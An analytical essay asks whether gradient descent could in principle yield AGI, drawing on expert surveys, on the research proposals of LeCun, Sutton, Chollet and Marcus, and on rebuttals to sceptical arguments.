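The result that sceptics quote most comes from a March 2025 report on the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In the survey for AAAI (2025), 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey was answered by 475 people. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students.

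Respondents chose which topics to answer, so the 76% is probably a share of only some of them. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% answered those on AI with a body, and 36% answered those in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the AAAI report. If a third of the sample answered the questions on AGI, the usual margin of error would be nearly 7 points. The 76% would still be a majority, but people who choose to answer questions about AGI may think differently from those who skip them.

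The press reported the result as if it were only about language models. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, replaced the survey's "current AI approaches" with "language models". Fortune (2025) presented the survey as support for LeCun, who had said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". His claim is narrower than the survey's, since current approaches also include game-playing programs and robots that learn by trial and error.

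Neither claim is about gradient descent. Scaling up means using more data, computing power and weights while keeping the design and training signal much the same. A respondent who thinks AGI needs lasting memory or experience of the physical world could answer "very unlikely" and still expect gradient descent to train a system that has it. Someone who said in 2016 that scaling up the language models of the day would never produce ChatGPT may well have been right. ChatGPT took a new design, the transformer, which engineers also train by gradient descent.

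Another AAAI question came closer to addressing neural networks as such. It was about the minimum share of symbolic techniques (explicit rules and logic) that a system would need for human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half, and 24.8% said at least three-quarters. Taken literally, the answers imply that most respondents think a neural network could not reason at a human level by itself. But a percentage of techniques has no clear meaning. A network that writes a program and then runs it might count as half symbolic, even if it learned to program entirely through gradient descent.

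AAAI also asked whether artificial evolution is a promising route to AI with a body. The 35% who agreed don't necessarily expect gradient descent to fail. In its chapter on such systems, the panel writes that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance, but argues that a system can't learn how to act just by reading or watching.

Other surveys ask about AGI built by any method. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events. In April and May 2026, it asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert said 80% and, if it happens, expected it by 2050. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly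 non-physical occupation.

Questions about what a panel will agree on are easy to misread. Experts who predict that 30% of the panel will one day call progress rapid may all expect progress to fall just short of rapid, so their forecast doesn't give rapid progress a 30% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* misinterpreted a question of this type, and the institute corrected the error after readers found it.

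In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. It asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047, assuming science continues without major disruption. It asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their forecast reached a 50% chance only in 2116. Since an occupation is a collection of tasks, the 69-year gap shows how much the answers depend on the wording.

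None of these surveys included a question about gradient descent, but in 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers which approaches would contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose several, and about 40% chose neural networks, fewer than chose cognitive science. These answers don't show how many thought neural networks couldn't succeed. Surveyors could find out by asking whether a network of any design, trained mainly by gradient descent, could be an AGI.

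### What four critics would build

Gradient descent has a place in the research programmes of all four of these prominent critics:

| Critic | Proposal | Role of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | A model that predicts the world in abstract terms and uses the predictions to plan | Most of the learning |
| Richard Sutton | An agent that keeps learning from the results of its actions | Most of the learning, with additions that keep the network able to learn |
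| François Chollet | A search for programs, guided by a network | Part of the learning: it trains the guide, while the search finds the programs |
| Gary Marcus | A network combined with explicit rules and stored knowledge | Part or most of the learning, depending on where the rules come from |

LeCun thinks that predicting raw data is the wrong task. To predict every pixel of the next second of video, a system would have to guess how each leaf on a tree will move, which is both impossible and useless. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary instead. An encoder network, E, turns a piece of video into a list of numbers. A predictor network, P, uses the list for the visible part, x, to predict the list for the hidden part, y:

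loss = distance between P(E(x)) and E(y)

Gradient descent reduces this loss, but it could do so uselessly by learning an encoder that gives the same numbers for every video, which makes the loss zero. JEPA's designers prevent this, for example by using a separate encoder for y whose weights slowly follow those of the main one. Once the model can predict the results of possible actions, a planner picks the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

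*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that a robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had never seen before. LeCun has since left Meta, and his company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion. The company hopes to build models that also predict cause and effect outside the physical world, for example to break a business goal into steps.

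Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects that language models learn from records of what people did instead of from the results of their own actions. In the 1980s he and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, which, like Samuel's checkers program, moves an earlier estimate closer to a later one. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, and after its opponent's reply at 45%. It then changes each weight by

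step size × (later estimate − earlier estimate) × slope of the earlier estimate

When temporal-difference learning trains a neural network, backpropagation computes the gradient. This isn't strictly descent on a fixed loss, because the same weights also produce the later estimate used as the target, but it still changes the weights a little at a time to reduce a measured error. Sutton was also among the researchers who found that networks can lose the ability to learn, and their remedy kept gradient descent and added some randomness.

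David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for his company, Ineffable Intelligence. He wants to reach superintelligence through experience and play, without imitating human data. Silver's AlphaZero and LeCun's JEPA both learn by gradient descent, although future systems from the two researchers' companies may not.

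Chollet departs further from current practice. In Deep Learning with Python he distinguishes judging similarity, such as recognising a beetle because it looks like other beetles, from matching structure exactly, such as noticing that two programs contain the same procedure. He thinks deep learning does the first well and the second badly. A short program that sorts five numbers will also sort ten, but he says a network trained to sort five would need retraining to sort ten.

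For exact structure, Chollet recommends program synthesis, which searches through possible programs for one that fits a few examples. The number of candidates grows very quickly with program length. With 50 possible instructions at each of 10 steps, there are about 10¹⁷ programs, but only 59,049 would remain if a network could narrow the choice to three instructions per step. Chollet would train such a network on millions of successful searches and save useful procedures in a shared library. Some parts of his future systems would have no gradient for backpropagation to compute, so he expects to need "a combination of discrete program search and gradient descent".

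Marcus's case for symbols goes back to an experiment he published in 1998. He trained a network to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it still output 0 as the last digit. People see the rule "copy the input", which applies to any number, whereas this network had learned each digit separately. Marcus wants to combine networks with rules of that kind. But the failure also depended on the network's design, because a network that uses the same weights for every digit would copy odd numbers correctly after the same training.

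Unreasonable Labs, a company that combines language models with symbolic reasoning, raised $13.5 million in March 2026. Its co-founder Yuan Cao compares a language model to a very dense net that always has some small holes. He doubts that a language model can invent truly new ideas on its own, so he wants to add a graph of concepts that can change after training. The company says its system designed a strong, flexible and light sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. But Transformer got a similar-looking design from Claude Opus 4.8, and scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades, so the example doesn't show that the symbolic part added anything new.

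### An argument against deep learning as a whole

Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, goes further than these four and argues that neural networks in general are a poor basis for AGI. He defines AGI more strictly than most, as a system that does any intellectual task faster and better than people.

Part of Sublime's argument is that backpropagation needs an error measure with a slope, and nobody can write a smooth formula for how good a conversation is. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such a formula. Suppose a network chooses answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise, and a judge gives A one point and B none. Each score is either 0 or 1, but the average score is p, which changes smoothly with the network's weights. So training needs only a way to tell better attempts from worse ones, as in Sublime's own example of AlphaGo Zero.

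He also warns that gradient descent will probably end in a local minimum, where every small change increases the error although better weights exist elsewhere. That may be true, but an AGI doesn't need the best possible weights, any more than a person needs the best possible brain. Local minima would be a barrier only if every one that training can reach fell short of human ability.

Sublime also objects that a network's input and output layers are fixed, and that changing the design means training again from scratch. This is too strong. OpenAI's engineers repeatedly altered a network during the ten months they spent training it to play the video game Dota 2, and continued from the existing weights each time. Fixed inputs and outputs aren't necessarily a serious limit either. People keep the same eyes and hands all their lives, and a network that outputs text can operate anything that accepts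 typed commands.

His most mathematical argument concerns systems that improve by training on their own successes. He measures how far a network's ability extends beyond its training examples, and assumes that, for a fixed network and problem, this extension shrinks to zero as the examples accumulate. Improvement must then stop, but it could stop above human ability. Suppose the first round of training adds 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total approaches 20, so if people score 18, the system passes them in the fourth round. The extension also shrinks to zero when the system has succeeded and its examples already cover the whole problem.

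Sublime calls neural networks "poor candidates" and often limits his criticism to their current form. He hasn't shown that gradient descent can't produce AGI, and he doesn't quite claim to.

### Rules that no slope leads to

A better argument for the full denial starts from the concern about exact rules that Chollet, Marcus and Sublime share. Changing one instruction in a working program usually breaks it, so a nearly correct program may score no better than one that is completely wrong, as with parity. Gradient descent can find only what it can approach gradually, so it will tend to find a smooth approximation of the rule, and this approximation will work near the training data. More data will enlarge the area where the approximation works but never turn it into the rule. If general intelligence consists of finding exact rules for new situations, no training of this kind will produce it.

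Unlike a list of current faults, this argument gives a reason why all gradient-trained networks should fail. It also fits some of the evidence, such as the impossible roads in the taxi model's map of Manhattan and the amount of data that networks need.

Chollet adds that most programs have no equivalent network of reasonable size. The theorems on representation contradict this for any program that runs reasonably fast. He also argues, more plausibly, that training may not find the right network.

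However, gradient descent could train a network to look for rules by writing down a guess, testing it and revising it, rather than find every rule itself. That skill does come in degrees, because a network that needs 100 attempts is better than one that needs 1,000, and training can reward the difference. Chollet relies on this when he proposes training a network to guide program search. To defend the argument, a sceptic would have to show that such guidance can never become good enough, or that finding rules requires something a network can't do even with notes and a computer.

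### The weight of expert opinion

Experts' opinions are most useful about systems they have built and tested. Their doubts about scaling up current designs are therefore evidence against the forecast that language models will become AGI, but much weaker evidence against the claim that gradient descent could in principle produce AGI. That claim also covers untried designs and training signals.

Experts have misjudged the pace of progress even on questions closer to their own work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three benchmarks of competition mathematics, exam questions and the comprehension of long texts. That is a reason to discount predictions that a measurable skill is far away, but a weaker reason to discount similar predictions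 about abilities that no benchmark measures well.

The founders of alternative laboratories need investors to believe that language models will stall, and the companies that sell language models need them to believe the opposite. Doubt from Demis Hassabis is therefore notable, because he heads one of those companies, Google DeepMind. He gives a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas. Even if he is right, gradient descent could train a system built on those ideas.

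An expert's reasons matter more than how many colleagues agree. A researcher who thinks some property rules out general intelligence in every gradient-trained network should explain why that property wouldn't also rule it out in the networks they propose.
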